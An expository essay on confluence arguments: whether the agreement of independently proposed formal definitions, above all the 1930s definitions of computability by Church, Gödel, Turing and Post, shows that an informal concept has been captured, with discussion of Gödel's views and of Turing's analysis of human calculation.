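# Agreement between independent definitions as evidence that a concept has been captured

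## What it means for separate definitions to agree

Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers sometimes propose several formal definitions of a single informal concept. Sometimes these definitions turn out to be equivalent, meaning that they apply to exactly the same things despite their different wording. The logician Robin Gandy called this *confluence*. In *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, Jason Zesheng Chen (2026) extends the term to almost any situation in which distinct attempts at something produce equivalent results. A *confluence argument* is an inference from such equivalence to some further claim.

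The standard example comes from the 1930s, when logicians were trying to define *effective calculability*, the informal concept of a function whose values a person could work out by following fixed rules. Their definitions looked nothing alike but yielded the same class of functions. Many people take this as strong evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealized computer) can compute every effectively calculable function. Others have since made similar arguments about random sequences, feasible computation and other concepts, sometimes based on much weaker agreement.

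### Concepts, definitions and extensions

An *informal concept* is a notion that people use and recognize before anyone has defined it mathematically. A *formal definition* is a precise mathematical statement that someone offers to stand in for it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing the first with the second *explication*. As Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) summarize in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, he wanted the new concept to preserve the ordinary use of the old one while being more exact, more fruitful and simpler. Carnap's own treatment of probability is a reason for caution. He found that the word covered at least two concepts: the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the frequency of an event in the long run. No single definition could therefore have captured "probability".

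The *extension* of a definition is the set of things to which it applies. Two definitions are *extensionally equivalent* if they have the same extension, even if they differ in meaning. For example, one definition of a regular triangle is a triangle with three equal sides, which a person can check with a ruler. Another is a triangle with three equal angles, which a person can check with a protractor. Euclid proved that each condition implies the other, so both definitions apply to the same triangles.

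A four-sided figure with equal sides can be any rhombus, and one with equal angles can be any rectangle. Only squares meet both conditions, and a square is what people mean by a regular four-sided figure. A geometer who had studied only triangles could therefore have proved that the two conditions are equivalent and wrongly concluded that regularity consists in having equal sides. The theorem would have been correct, but the conclusion would have been wrong because the theorem covers only triangles and regularity also applies to other polygons.

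Checking whether two definitions have the same extension can require a choice about how to represent the things they apply to. A Turing machine manipulates strings of symbols, while Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, another 1930s formalism, manipulates expressions. To compare the functions on numbers that each computes, we first have to decide how to write a number in each. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) points out that Turing's 1937 proof of the equivalence relies on unary notation, in which a number is a row of strokes, and argues that the equivalence as usually stated has not, formally speaking, been properly established. This hardly threatens computability, since a machine can convert strokes to ordinary digits and back. But the conversion is an extra step, and the corresponding step in other fields causes problems.

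### How exact the agreement is

"Agreement" covers relationships of very different strength. From strongest to weakest:

1. Identical extension. The definitions apply to exactly the same things, and one disputed item is enough to refute the claim.
2. Agreement up to an additive constant. Here the definitions assign numbers, and there is some constant *c* such that |A(x) − B(x)| ≤ *c* for every object x. Typically the gap comes from a *free parameter*, a choice the definition leaves to its user, such as which programming language to use when measuring the length of a program. Since *c* does not grow with x, it matters less and less for large values. Nothing keeps it small, however, and for a short x it can swamp the quantity of interest.
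3. Agreement up to a polynomial. Whatever one kind of machine does in *t* steps, the other does in at most p(*t*) steps, where p is a fixed polynomial. The gap now grows. If p(*t*) = *t*², a million steps on one machine may become a trillion on the other.
4. Agreement only in a limited domain, as with equal sides and equal angles.
5. The same formula with different interpretations. The physicist Richard Feynman remarked that the equations for many different physical situations look exactly alike once one swaps the letters, a remark that Chen (2024), in *Confluence and Classification*, takes up. Someone who has solved one set of equations has solved the other, but it does not follow that the letters stand for the same thing.
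6. Mere correlation. Two measures tend to rise and fall together over the cases someone has tried. There is no theorem, and the next case may break the pattern.

Whether two definitions agree exactly or only roughly depends partly on the question. Running times on different machines match only up to a polynomial, but whether a problem has *some* polynomial-time solution has the same answer for every typical deterministic machine. The textbook author Michael Sipser, whom Chen quotes, uses this to set the choice of machine aside. The rough match between running times becomes an exact match between classes of problems, but the class doesn't distinguish a problem that takes *n* steps from one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰.

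Proofs of equivalence also differ in the standard of equivalence they establish, so "provably equivalent" is not very informative until one knows which standard is meant. Chen and Toby Meadows, in *Teasing Apart Definitional Equivalence* (2025), discuss second-order arithmetic and a theory of countable sets. Logicians have long known that the two theories translate into each other well enough to be called bi-interpretable. In 2024 Enayat and Łełyk showed that the theories are not definitionally equivalent, which is a stricter standard.

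### The confluence argument

Chen writes the confluence argument as a template with a blank at the end: the fact that we have all these equivalences is evidence for such-and-such. If "these definitions have captured the concept" goes in the blank, the argument needs premises something like these:

1. Several people each offered a formal definition of the same informal concept.
2. They arrived at their definitions separately, from different starting ideas.
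3. The definitions have the same extension.
4. If the definitions had missed the concept, they would probably have missed it in different ways, and so would have disagreed.

The conclusion is that the shared extension is probably the extension of the informal concept.

The first two premises are matters of history, mathematicians can prove the third, and the fourth is a judgment about probability that no theorem supplies. The fourth premise fails whenever all the definitions share a mistake or assumption, called a *systematic error*. For example, two thermometers from the same badly calibrated batch will agree with each other, but both will be wrong.

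The third premise alone cannot show that the definitions capture the concept. Let A and B be the extensions of two definitions and C the extension of the informal concept. The equivalence theorem gives A = B. It follows only that A = C if and only if B = C, so the definitions are right together or wrong together. Adding a tenth equivalent definition does not change this, because C appears in none of the theorems, since nobody has a mathematical description of it. Stephen Kleene, one of the founders of computability theory, held that the original notion is too vague to permit a proof, and so "we require evidence" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*). Saul Kripke later argued that a proof is possible, but he starts from the claim that computation is a special form of deduction, so his argument does not depend on how many definitions agree.

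Definitions can agree with one another and still all fail to capture a concept. In 1935 Rózsa Péter studied the primitive recursive functions, which are built from very simple functions by a restricted kind of step-by-step definition. As Chen recounts, she added two apparently more powerful kinds of recursion and got exactly the same class. She also found that a more restricted kind was enough to generate it. Anyone who had proposed these as definitions of effective calculability would have been misled by their agreement, because the class omits the Ackermann function, which a person with enough paper and patience can calculate by rule. Péter's variants all elaborate a single scheme, and the second premise is meant to exclude such cases.

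### What mathematicians use agreement for

Capturing a concept is only one reason people want confluence, and it may not be the main one in everyday mathematics. In the 2026 paper, Chen reviews mathematicians' published remarks and distinguishes three practical uses.

The most modest use of agreement between definitions is to guess further equivalences, which Chen calls Conjecture Heuristic. Stephen Wolfram conjectured that a certain class of cellular automata (grids of cells that update by simple local rules) could carry out any computation, and a proof later followed for one of them, Rule 110. Wolfram could make the guess because he had seen similar systems turn out that way, without needing a view about the correct definition of computation. Chen concedes that this is mostly ordinary induction.

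The second use is Rigor Assurance. A mathematician who has seen many formalizations of "algorithm" coincide describes a procedure in words and trusts that a formal version exists. Authors often label this step "by the Church–Turing thesis", but it also works where there is no prior concept for a thesis to be about. For example, there was no everyday notion of infinitely long calculation, yet logicians who study a generalized computation that runs through infinitely many steps also write informal proofs and appeal to "some kind of Church-Turing thesis". They rely on their experience in translating informal proofs into formal ones.

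The third property, *coding invariance*, means that a result stays the same whichever acceptable way one represents the objects. Udi Boker and Nachum Dershowitz give an example of what can go wrong without it. Finding a route through a network that visits every node exactly once is a notoriously hard problem. If someone describes each network by listing its nodes in the order of such a route, when there is one, a program can solve the problem quickly by checking the list, but only because that person already did the hard part.

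Quantum computing provides a real example of a definition that was adjusted to agree with another. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined quantum Turing machines without restricting the amplitudes, the numbers that govern a machine's transitions. Leonard Adleman and two colleagues showed that such machines could decide sets that no ordinary Turing machine can, because the digits of an amplitude can encode the answers to uncomputable questions. Bernstein and Vazirani's 1997 version allows only efficiently computable amplitudes, and its machines compute the same things as classical ones. The change was sensible, since the extra power had come from the amplitudes, but a definition adjusted until it agrees is weaker evidence in a confluence argument than one that agreed from the start.

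None of these uses requires the definitions to have captured a concept. Mathematicians often rely on equivalences, and even cite the Church–Turing thesis by name, but this is poor evidence that they have examined and accepted the philosophical claim.

A sequel was to cover philosophical uses. PhilPeople, an index of philosophers' publications, listed Part 1 but no Part 2 as of June 2026, but a chapter of Chen's 2024 dissertation covers the same topic. In it, Chen distinguishes three conclusions people draw from confluence: that a definition is correct, that a line of research is fruitful, and that a notion is robust.

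Correctness, which Chen calls Joint-carving, is the conclusion of the argument above. He compares that argument with the case for atoms. Jean Perrin obtained matching values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, from phenomena as different as radioactivity and the viscosity of gases. Yet different methods for computing atomic weights had already converged by 1860 without settling whether atoms exist. Chen, following Penelope Maddy, favors the view that Perrin's experiments on the jittering of suspended particles mattered because they came close to detecting molecules directly. The counterpart for definitions is what Juliette Kennedy calls *grounding*, a direct analysis of the informal concept that shows why one definition fits it.

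Fruitfulness, or Remarkable Coincidence, requires much less. Two natural ways of representing measure-preserving transformations, which rearrange a space without changing the size of any region, turned out to give the same typical properties. Matthew Foreman generalized this into a thesis about all such representations. He defined "representation" using conditions that blocked easy counterexamples and suited the existing mathematics. He was not trying to match an older concept, and this did not hurt the research.

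Robustness, or Counterexample Resistance, means that a notion survives attempts to strengthen or weaken its definition. Kurt Gödel's constructible universe is a collection of sets built in stages, each adding the sets that first-order logic can define from the stage before. Kennedy, Menachem Magidor and Jouko Väänänen replaced first-order logic with a range of stronger logics and got the same universe. Kennedy suggested that something like a Church–Turing thesis holds here. Maddy doubted it, because a graduated series of extensions of one logic does not provide conceptually distinct, independently motivated definitions. Chen agrees with Maddy and compares the result to giving a computer a list of answers it could have worked out for itself, which unsurprisingly doesn't let it compute anything new. Péter's functions are stable in the same way, which shows how little this stability implies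 about correctness.

### What to ask of each case

Assessing a claim of agreement starts with the history of the definitions, in particular how independent their authors were and what they all took for granted. Two authors who read each other's drafts, or who both set out to match an earlier result, have produced something closer to one definition than two. Even authors who have never met can share a teacher, a textbook or an idealization that everyone in the field regards as harmless.

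The strength of this evidence also depends on how exact the mathematical agreement is, over what domain it holds, which free parameters someone had to fix to obtain it, and whether the concept has serious rival definitions. If a rival has its own group of equivalent definitions, agreement supports both and can't be used to choose between them.

Agreement between definitions leaves open whether any analysis ties one of them to the informal concept itself. Ladha and colleagues count the stability of polynomial time across machine models as a reason to find it plausible as a definition of feasible computation, but they acknowledge that such reasons are not a derivation of the definition from the intuitive notion.

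## How separate definitions of computability came to coincide

### A problem that called for a definition

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or "decision problem", the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a mechanical method for deciding, in a finite number of steps, whether any given formula is provable in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Logicians already had methods for parts of this logic. Truth tables work for formulas without "all" or "some", and in 1915 Leopold Löwenheim had found a method for formulas whose predicates apply to one thing at a time, like "is red" but not "is taller than". Hilbert and Ackermann expected that a method would be found for the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they cut the sentence saying so from the 1938 edition of their book.

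If someone had found the method and written it down, other logicians would have recognized it without a definition of "method". But proving that no such method exists means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and that requires defining what counts as one.

The same need arises in number theory. Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, asks for an effectively calculable function f such that f(n) = 2 exactly when xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Without the requirement that f be effectively calculable, the problem would be trivial, because some such function obviously exists.

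### A first class that was too small

Logicians already had a class that looked promising, the primitive recursive functions. The class contains a few trivial functions, such as adding one, and everything that can be built from them by substitution and recursion. Substitution plugs functions into each other. Recursion defines a function f by fixing f(0) and giving a rule for getting f(x + 1) from x and f(x). It yields addition as repeated adding of one, multiplication as repeated addition, and exponentiation as repeated multiplication. Gödel relied on these functions in his 1931 incompleteness proof and called them simply "recursive".

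In a 1925 lecture Hilbert continued the series beyond exponentiation. Shen (2020), in *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky*, gives the equations:

- φ₁(a, b) = a + b
- φₙ₊₁(a, 1) = a
- φₙ₊₁(a, b + 1) = φₙ(a, φₙ₊₁(a, b))

With a = b = 3, the first three levels give 6, 9 and 27. The fourth gives 3²⁷, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Each level is primitive recursive on its own, but Ackermann proved that the function that also takes n as an input, now called the Ackermann function, is not. Roughly, a primitive recursive definition nests a fixed number of recursions, which limits how fast its values can grow, and φₙ eventually passes every such limit as n increases. A person can still calculate the Ackermann function from its equations, so the class of primitive recursive functions is too small to include everything computable.

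The class of primitive recursive functions also had to be too small for a more general reason. One can list all the primitive recursive definitions of one-input functions by rule, giving functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Anyone can then calculate the function d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, but it is not on the list because it differs from each fₙ at input n. This *diagonal argument* shows that any definition of computability is too narrow if one can list its instances by rule with a guarantee that each yields a value for every input.

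### Four definitions and one function

Church invented the lambda calculus while seeking a new logical foundation for mathematics that would avoid the known paradoxes, as Zach explains in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*. He was not trying to define calculability. The foundation included a notation for functions. The expression "x² + 1" could mean a number or a function, so Church wrote λx[x² + 1] for the function. Applying this function to 3 means substituting 3 for x.

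A surprising amount can still be expressed when formulas consist only of variables, λ and the application of one formula to another, without even numbers or a plus sign. Church represented each number by a formula, called a numeral, that applies a function that many times. The numeral for 3 is λfx.f(f(f(x))), which applies f three times, starting with x. To add n to m, one applies "add one" n times, starting with m. A function is *λ-definable* if there is a formula whose application to the numeral for any n reduces by substitution to the numeral for the function's value at n.

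The *predecessor function* takes each number to the one before it. Church counted from 1, so the predecessor of 1 is 1 by convention. This looks like the easiest function there is, but Church's numerals can only repeat an operation, and there is no obvious way to take a repetition off. Kleene, then Church's student, found one in a dentist's office in early 1932. He kept track of three numbers at once and repeated the step

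(a, b, c) → (b, c, c + 1)

starting from (1, 1, 1). To find the predecessor of 4, take four steps: (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5). The first entry is now 3. Church, when Kleene showed him, said he had just about convinced himself that no λ-definition existed, according to Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*. Kleene had earlier thought of a different way to write numbers as formulas, which made the predecessor immediate, but Church wanted to keep his own numerals because they suited definitions by repetition. The difficulty had come from the coding and not from the function.

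*General recursiveness* defines functions by equations. In a 1931 letter to Gödel, the French logician Jacques Herbrand suggested that a function is recursive if it is the only solution to a set of equations. In lectures at Princeton in 1934, Gödel added the requirement that exactly one value be derivable from the equations for each input, using only two rules, which are substituting numerals for variables and replacing equals with equals. This restriction matters because László Kalmár later found equations whose only solution is not computable.

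For the predecessor, two equations suffice:

- P(1) = 1
- P(S(x)) = x

Here S means "add one", so 4 is S(S(S(1))). Substituting S(S(1)) for x in the second equation gives P(4) = 3. Hilbert's equations for φ, rewritten in this notation, also meet the definition, so φ is general recursive even though it is not primitive recursive.

The machines in Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, work on a tape divided into squares. A machine has finitely many states and scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol together determine whether it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. Suppose a row of n strokes stands for n, and the machine starts in state A on the rightmost stroke. This table computes the predecessor:

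| State | Scanned square | Action | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | erase it, move left | B |
| B | stroke | none | stop |
| B | blank | move right, print a stroke | stop |

Given four strokes, the machine erases one, finds another to its left and stops with three. If it starts with only one stroke, it finds a blank there instead and puts the stroke back.

Turing's machines printed endless sequences of 0s and 1s rather than taking an input and stopping, and he read a function's values from the number of 1s between successive 0s. Kleene doubted that this was the easiest method and switched to finite blocks of strokes in his 1941 lectures. This produced another version of Turing computability, which required its own equivalence proof.

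*Finite Combinatory Processes* (Post, 1936) describes a worker in an endless row of boxes. The worker can mark a box, erase a mark, move right, move left, and check whether the current box has a mark. The worker follows a numbered list of instructions that specify which act to perform and which instruction to follow next. The table above can be rewritten as such a list almost line by line. Post expected his process to be equivalent to recursiveness but did not prove it.

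### How the proofs of equivalence work

One of these systems manipulates formulas, another equations and a third marks on a tape. To compare them, logicians used a device from Gödel's 1931 paper that turns any string of symbols into a number. In Church's version, λ has the number 1, the variable a has 17, an opening bracket has 11 and a closing bracket has 13. The formula λa[a], which returns whatever one gives it, then becomes

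2¹ × 3¹⁷ × 5¹¹ × 7¹⁷ × 11¹³

with one prime for each position in the string. Anyone who factors this number can recover the formula. A rule for changing one formula into another becomes a piece of arithmetic.

If a formula F λ-defines a function, a recursive procedure can compute the same function. The procedure starts with the code number for F applied to n, lists the code numbers of all the formulas that the permitted steps can produce from it, and stops at the first one that codes a numeral. General recursiveness allows this because it allows a search for the least number that meets a condition.

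For the opposite direction, Kleene had already found λ-formulas for every primitive recursion and for this kind of search. He then showed that every general recursive function f has the form

f(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y))

where e codes the equations, T checks whether y codes a completed calculation for the input x, μy picks the least such y, and U reads off the answer. Both T and U are primitive recursive. A single unlimited search is therefore all that the general recursive functions need beyond the primitive recursive ones, and since λ-formulas can do it, every general recursive function is λ-definable.

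The search also explains why the diagonal argument no longer works. If nothing meets the condition, the search goes on forever, and Kleene called his λ-formula the "perpetual motion function". When Church proposed that the λ-definable functions were all the effectively calculable ones, Kleene tried to refute him by diagonalizing. He "became overnight a supporter of the thesis" when he found that the construction could not be carried out effectively, because no rule picks out exactly the formulas that always give a value.

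In an appendix dated 28 August 1936, Turing outlined a proof that λ-definability is equivalent to computability by his machines. One of his machines can write out the formulas into which a given λ-formula converts until it reaches a numeral it recognizes. Conversely, a single number can encode a machine's tape, position and state at each step. The function from each number to the next is λ-definable, so applying it repeatedly reproduces the machine's run. Turing published a detailed proof in 1937. These translations preserve which functions a system computes but not how long the computation takes.

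Kleene observed that his method applies directly to any of the known characterizations. This makes later equivalences less surprising than the first. If each step of a system can be described by recursion, and the system can repeat its steps without limit, the same proof will show that it computes nothing new. The method also exposes an assumption that all the definitions share. Church argued that neither algorithms nor derivations in a formal logic could lead to a wider class of functions, but he took it for granted that each step was recursive. In *Computability and Recursion*, Soare calls this the fatal weakness in the argument. Turing closed the gap by analyzing what a human calculator can do.

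Once computability had been defined, the decision problem could be answered. Church showed that no recursive function decides, for every λ-formula, whether its substitutions ever end. Turing showed that no machine decides, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. Each concluded from his result that first-order logic has no decision method, Church in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) and Turing in his paper a few months later. This conclusion covers every possible method only if the Church–Turing thesis is true.

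### Who knew about whose work

The first two definitions, λ-definability and general recursiveness, came together at Princeton. Church taught his logic there in the autumn of 1931, and Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser wrote their dissertations under him. By late 1933 λ-definability was circulating among the logicians there. In the spring of 1934 Kleene and Rosser proved that Church's full logical system was inconsistent, which left the lambda calculus as the part worth saving. They also took the notes for Gödel's lectures on general recursiveness that spring. Church announced his thesis to the American Mathematical Society in April 1935, stated in terms of recursiveness.

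The footnotes to Church's paper show that the work on the two definitions overlapped. They credit λ-definability to Church and Kleene, and recursiveness to Herbrand and Gödel, but credit Kleene with the main changes to Gödel's version. Kleene also did most of the work of proving the two equivalent, with help from Church and Rosser.

This counts against independence, but less than one might think. Gödel had no wish to match λ-definability, which he considered "thoroughly unsatisfactory" as a definition of calculability, and he was not yet convinced that his own definition covered every kind of recursion. Church had also made a prediction that could easily have failed. He recalled in a letter of November 1935 that he had told Gödel he would undertake to prove that λ-definability included any definition Gödel proposed that seemed even partially satisfactory. Gödel proposed one soon afterwards,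 and λ-definability did include it.

Turing, working in Cambridge, England, heard Max Newman lecture on Gödel's theorem and the decision problem in the spring of 1935 and gave Newman his solution in April 1936. He learned of the Princeton work just before sending the paper off, so he wrote the appendix after the definition. Post was working in New York, and his paper reached the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in October 1936. The editor added a note that Post had written it entirely independently of Turing's, but Post had read Church and knew which class of functions he hoped to obtain.

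The definitions had, on a reasonable count, three separate starting points: a notation for functions, systems of equations, and a person or machine making marks one at a time. Turing and Post reached the third independently of each other. But everyone involved had studied Gödel's 1931 paper and was thinking about formal systems of the kind Hilbert had made central to logic.

Church wrote in a footnote that the agreement added to the strength of his other reasons. Post wanted stronger evidence, so he planned to formulate wider and wider processes and show that each one reduced to his original. Until that succeeded, he considered Church's identification a "working hypothesis", and he complained that calling it a definition hid the need to keep checking it. He thought the hypothesis would become something like a natural law if the program worked.

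### Kleene's evidence and later arrivals

In his 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*, Kleene put the case for the thesis under four headings, and agreement between definitions was only one of them. Another was the experience that every effectively calculable function anyone had examined had turned out to be recursive, as had every method of building new ones from old, while attempts to get outside the class had failed. A third was Turing's analysis. The last was that formal logics and symbolic algorithms give only recursive functions, provided that their basic operations are recursive.

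Beginning with the predecessor function, Kleene spent the months after February 1932 finding λ-definitions for calculable functions that he and Church thought of. Each example tested λ-definability against a function people already recognized as calculable, which an equivalence theorem can't do. The same kind of test had ruled out primitive recursiveness as a definition of calculability, because Ackermann's function is calculable but not primitive recursive. No one has found a comparable counterexample to the later definitions.

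Kleene wrote, in a passage that Chen quotes, that when widely different notions lead to the same class, this is "a strong indication that this class is fundamental". Calling a class fundamental is a weaker claim than calling it correct, because a class can matter a great deal to mathematics without matching the concept people had in mind.

Later definitions included Post's canonical systems, which rewrite strings of symbols (1943), Andrei Markov's algorithms (1951) and Raymond Smullyan's elementary formal systems (1961). Kleene describes the last two as akin to Post's. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a machine that transforms a network of connected points instead of a tape, and in a 1952 thesis his student Vladimir Uspensky proved it equivalent to the earlier definitions. Kolmogorov thought that his machine made the idea of an algorithm especially clear, so its equivalence to the older definitions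 could justify them. On this view, an equivalence theorem extends any justification for one definition to the others.

These later authors all knew which class an acceptable definition had to produce, and a definition that produced a different class would probably have looked like a mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement of the 1930s. The informal concept has also changed. Shen remarks that almost no one today learned what an algorithm is before having some programming experience.

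Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator he designed in the 1830s, is a much earlier case that avoids this problem. Soare reports Gandy's observation that the operations Babbage proposed, given unlimited memory, yield exactly the Turing computable functions. Babbage cannot have been aiming at this class, because nobody had defined it yet. But he did not define calculability himself, and it was Gandy, a twentieth-century logician, who found a definition in his design.

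### Where the agreement stops

All of this concerns whole numbers and things that can be coded as whole numbers, such as formulas. A real number may have infinitely many digits with no pattern, so no finite string on the tape can represent it. In 1936 Turing wrote that he could not define computable functions of a real variable in general, because there is "no general method of describing a real number". He settled for functions of computable numbers, those whose digits a machine can print. He planned a later paper on functions of a real variable but never wrote it.

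Mathematicians have since developed at least two answers. In *computable analysis*, a program receives the input as a sequence of increasingly accurate approximations and must approximate the output to any requested precision. The exponential function eˣ is computable in this sense. To get ten correct digits, the program reads enough digits of x and adds enough terms of the standard series. But no program of this kind can test whether x = 0. If the first million digits are all zeros, the next might not be, and a program that stops there and answers "yes" will give the same answer for some tiny number that isn't zero.

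Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed a different model in 1989. Their machine stores real numbers exactly and can add, subtract, multiply, divide or compare two of them in one step. It can therefore test whether x = 0 in one step, but it cannot compute the exponential function. Any run that ends has done a finite amount of arithmetic, so its output is one polynomial in x divided by another. There are only countably many possible sequences of steps but uncountably many real numbers, so some single sequence would have to give the right answer for uncountably many values of x. No ratio of polynomials agrees with eˣ at that many points.

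Neither class contains the other, so neither model is simply a more restrictive version of the other. Both give the ordinary computable functions on whole numbers but differ on the reals, as in the earlier example of equal sides and equal angles. The agreement of the 1930s is therefore no evidence about which model is right for the reals. Perhaps neither is, since one idealizes calculation with approximate measurements and the other idealizes exact algebra.

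Functions that take other functions as inputs cause similar trouble. Logicians call this computability at *higher types*, and John Longley's surveys of the field describe several inequivalent notions of it. What counts as computable depends largely on what it means to be given a function. Suppose f is a function that may have no value for some inputs, and the task is to answer "yes" if either f(0) or f(1) has a value. A program that receives the code for f can alternate between the two calculations, one step at a time, and answer as soon as either finishes. A program that can only request one value and wait for it may wait forever for whichever value it requests first, even if the other exists. The task is computable in the first sense but not in the second, and the informal idea of following a rule doesn't determine which sense to use.

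## Why Turing's analysis convinced Gödel when equivalence did not

### What Gödel said, and when

*Step by Recursive Step* (2014) dates Church's first formulation of his thesis to February or March 1934, more than a year before he announced it. Gödel, who was lecturing in Princeton that spring, rejected it. Historians know of the rejection only secondhand, and Gödel's later remarks span nearly forty years, so it helps to identify which are in his own words.

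| When | What Gödel said | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1934 | Defining calculability as λ-definability is "thoroughly unsatisfactory" | Church's letter to Kleene of November 1935, which Kleene quoted in 1981 |
| 1934 | He was "not at all convinced" that his recursive functions covered every recursion | Gödel, looking back in 1965 |
| Late 1930s | Turing established the correct definition of mechanical computability "beyond any doubt" | Gödel, unpublished manuscript |
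| 1946 | Computability does not depend on the formalism one chooses | Gödel, Princeton lecture |
| 1951 | Turing's way of defining a finite procedure is the "most satisfactory" | Gödel, Gibbs Lecture |
| 1963–64 | Turing's work gives an "unquestionably adequate" definition of a formal system | Gödel, notes added to earlier work |
| 1968 | Only Turing's paper had "completely convinced" him | Gödel, letter to Georg Kreisel |
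| 1972 | Turing made a "philosophical error" about the mind | Gödel, note |
| Published 1996 | Turing's definition is "both correct and unique" | Hao Wang, reporting a remark Gödel made to him |

Gödel proved the incompleteness theorems in 1931 for one particular system. To extend them to every formal system, he had to define what a formal system is, which required defining what it means to check a proof mechanically.

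According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*, Gödel's doubts about λ-definability were probably why Church announced the thesis in terms of recursiveness instead. But the proof that the two notions are equivalent did not remove Gödel's doubts about recursiveness. In the 1968 letter, quoted in *Gödel, Turing and the Iconic/Performative Axis* (Kennedy 2022), Gödel recalls that the full generality of the incompleteness theorems began to seem plausible to him in 1935 because of an observation of his own, but that he was convinced only by Turing's analysis.

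Documents from the time complicate this recollection. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, points out that Gödel gave a surprising reason for confidence in the manuscript of the late 1930s. Gödel wrote that Turing had shown that the recursive functions are exactly those that a machine with finitely many parts can compute when someone writes the inputs on a slip of paper, puts it in and turns the crank. That is an equivalence theorem, and Gödel did not mention Turing's account of how a person calculates. So an equivalence seems to have persuaded Gödel after all, but it connected recursiveness to something he already recognized as mechanical, whereas Church had offered him an equivalence between two systems of symbols.

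### An error the definitions could share

Kreisel raised the general objection in 1965, asking "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Elliott Mendelson made the point more mildly in 1990, saying that all the equivalent notions might define something related to effective computability but not identical with it. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, call the argument from agreement weak, though they grant that the notion these definitions share is robust.

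This objection is weak until someone identifies an error that the definitions might share. One candidate is Church's assumption that each step of an algorithm is recursive, which Sieg calls the "stumbling block" in the 1936 argument. Church could properly assume only that each step is effectively calculable. When he interpreted this to mean recursive, he was assuming his own thesis for single steps.

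Suppose someone proposed a rule that, in one step, replaces any program with 1 if the program eventually stops and with 0 if it doesn't. No recursive function does this. Everyone would refuse to count it as an elementary step, but Church's argument gives no reason to refuse except the thesis itself. The equivalence proofs have the same gap. If people could take some more powerful elementary step when they calculate, all the definitions would leave it out and still agree.

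Kripke's argument, which treats a computation as a deduction in first-order logic, faces a similar complaint. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, report Michael Rabin's objection that a person who doubts the thesis can equally well suppose a stronger logic exists, whose proofs an effective machine could check but no Turing machine could.

### Turing's human calculator

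Turing asked what a person does when calculating by rote with pencil and paper. In 1936 "computer" was the name of this person's job. Turing's main argument, which he labeled I, places these limits on the calculator:

1. There are finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ too little to tell apart. The limit costs almost nothing, because a string of symbols can do the work of a new one, as "47" does.
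2. The calculator can observe at most some fixed number *B* of squares at once. Turing's example was a pair of long rows of 9s, one a digit longer than the other, which nobody can tell apart at a glance.
3. When the calculator looks somewhere new, each new square lies within some fixed distance *L* of a square just observed.
4. There are finitely many states of mind. With infinitely many, some would again be close enough to confuse, and a calculator who needs to keep track of more can write it down.
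5. Each elementary operation changes at most one symbol, in an observed square, or else moves the calculator's attention. Either may come with a change in state of mind.

The state of mind and the observed symbols together determine what the calculator does next.

Someone adding 47 and 85 on squared paper only has to remember, between columns, whether to carry a 1. A column can hold 10 × 10 pairs of digits, with or without a carry, so a table of 200 entries covers every full column, even in numbers with a million digits. For example, one entry is for a person who is carrying 1 and sees 4 and 8, who then writes 3, moves left and carries 1.

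If there are *k* symbols and *n* states of mind, the calculator can be in at most *n* × *k*ᴮ different situations. This number is finite, so a finite table can describe everything the calculator might do. Turing then imagined a machine that scans *B* squares at once, moves up to *L* squares at a time and follows the table, with internal states in place of states of mind. An ordinary Turing machine can imitate this one by visiting the *B* squares one by one and using extra internal states to keep track of what it has found. Finitely many extra states are enough because there are only finitely many things it could find.

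A Turing machine can therefore compute whatever a person within these limits can calculate. The converse is easy to prove, since a person can follow a machine's table by hand. Mendelson considered that half of the thesis as clearly proved as anything in mathematics.

Turing argues without reference to recursive functions or the λ-calculus. He removes the stumbling block by breaking the steps down until a finite table obviously covers them, which the earlier definitions had not done. Sieg observes that even Gödel's system of equations violates Turing's limits, because replacing a numeral in one step requires recognizing it at a glance, however long it is. Church wrote in 1937 that Turing's definition made the identification with effectiveness immediately evident. Kleene later called the definition "intrinsically persuasive", but said that λ-definability was not and that general recursiveness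 scarcely was.

### The steps that critics doubt

Turing replaced the two-dimensional paper with a tape and remarked only that two dimensions are not essential to computation. This is harmless for the addition, since one can write the columns one after another and keep the squares of each column together. But the working may fill a grid that keeps growing. Copying a grid of width *w* onto a tape row by row puts each square *w* squares away from the one directly below it, and no fixed *L* is large enough for every *w*. A machine can still get from one square to the other by leaving markers and moving along the tape in steps, so it computes the same functions, but more slowly. Turing didn't give this additional argument. Gandy, who thought highly of the proof, complained that Turing was "much too" brief here.

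Dershowitz and Gurevich doubt the step more broadly. They note that calculators might use more elaborate arrangements than a grid, and ask how certain it is that a string of symbols can encode all of them. Sieg agrees that Turing's reasoning is rigorous only for calculators who already work along a line, though he and John Byrnes have extended it to very general networks of symbols.

Dershowitz and Gurevich also call the limit on states of mind debatable. But Turing gave another argument, which he labeled III, that doesn't need to mention minds. The calculator could stop after every step and leave a note explaining how to carry out the next step and write the next note. The notes and the symbols on the paper then determine the whole calculation.

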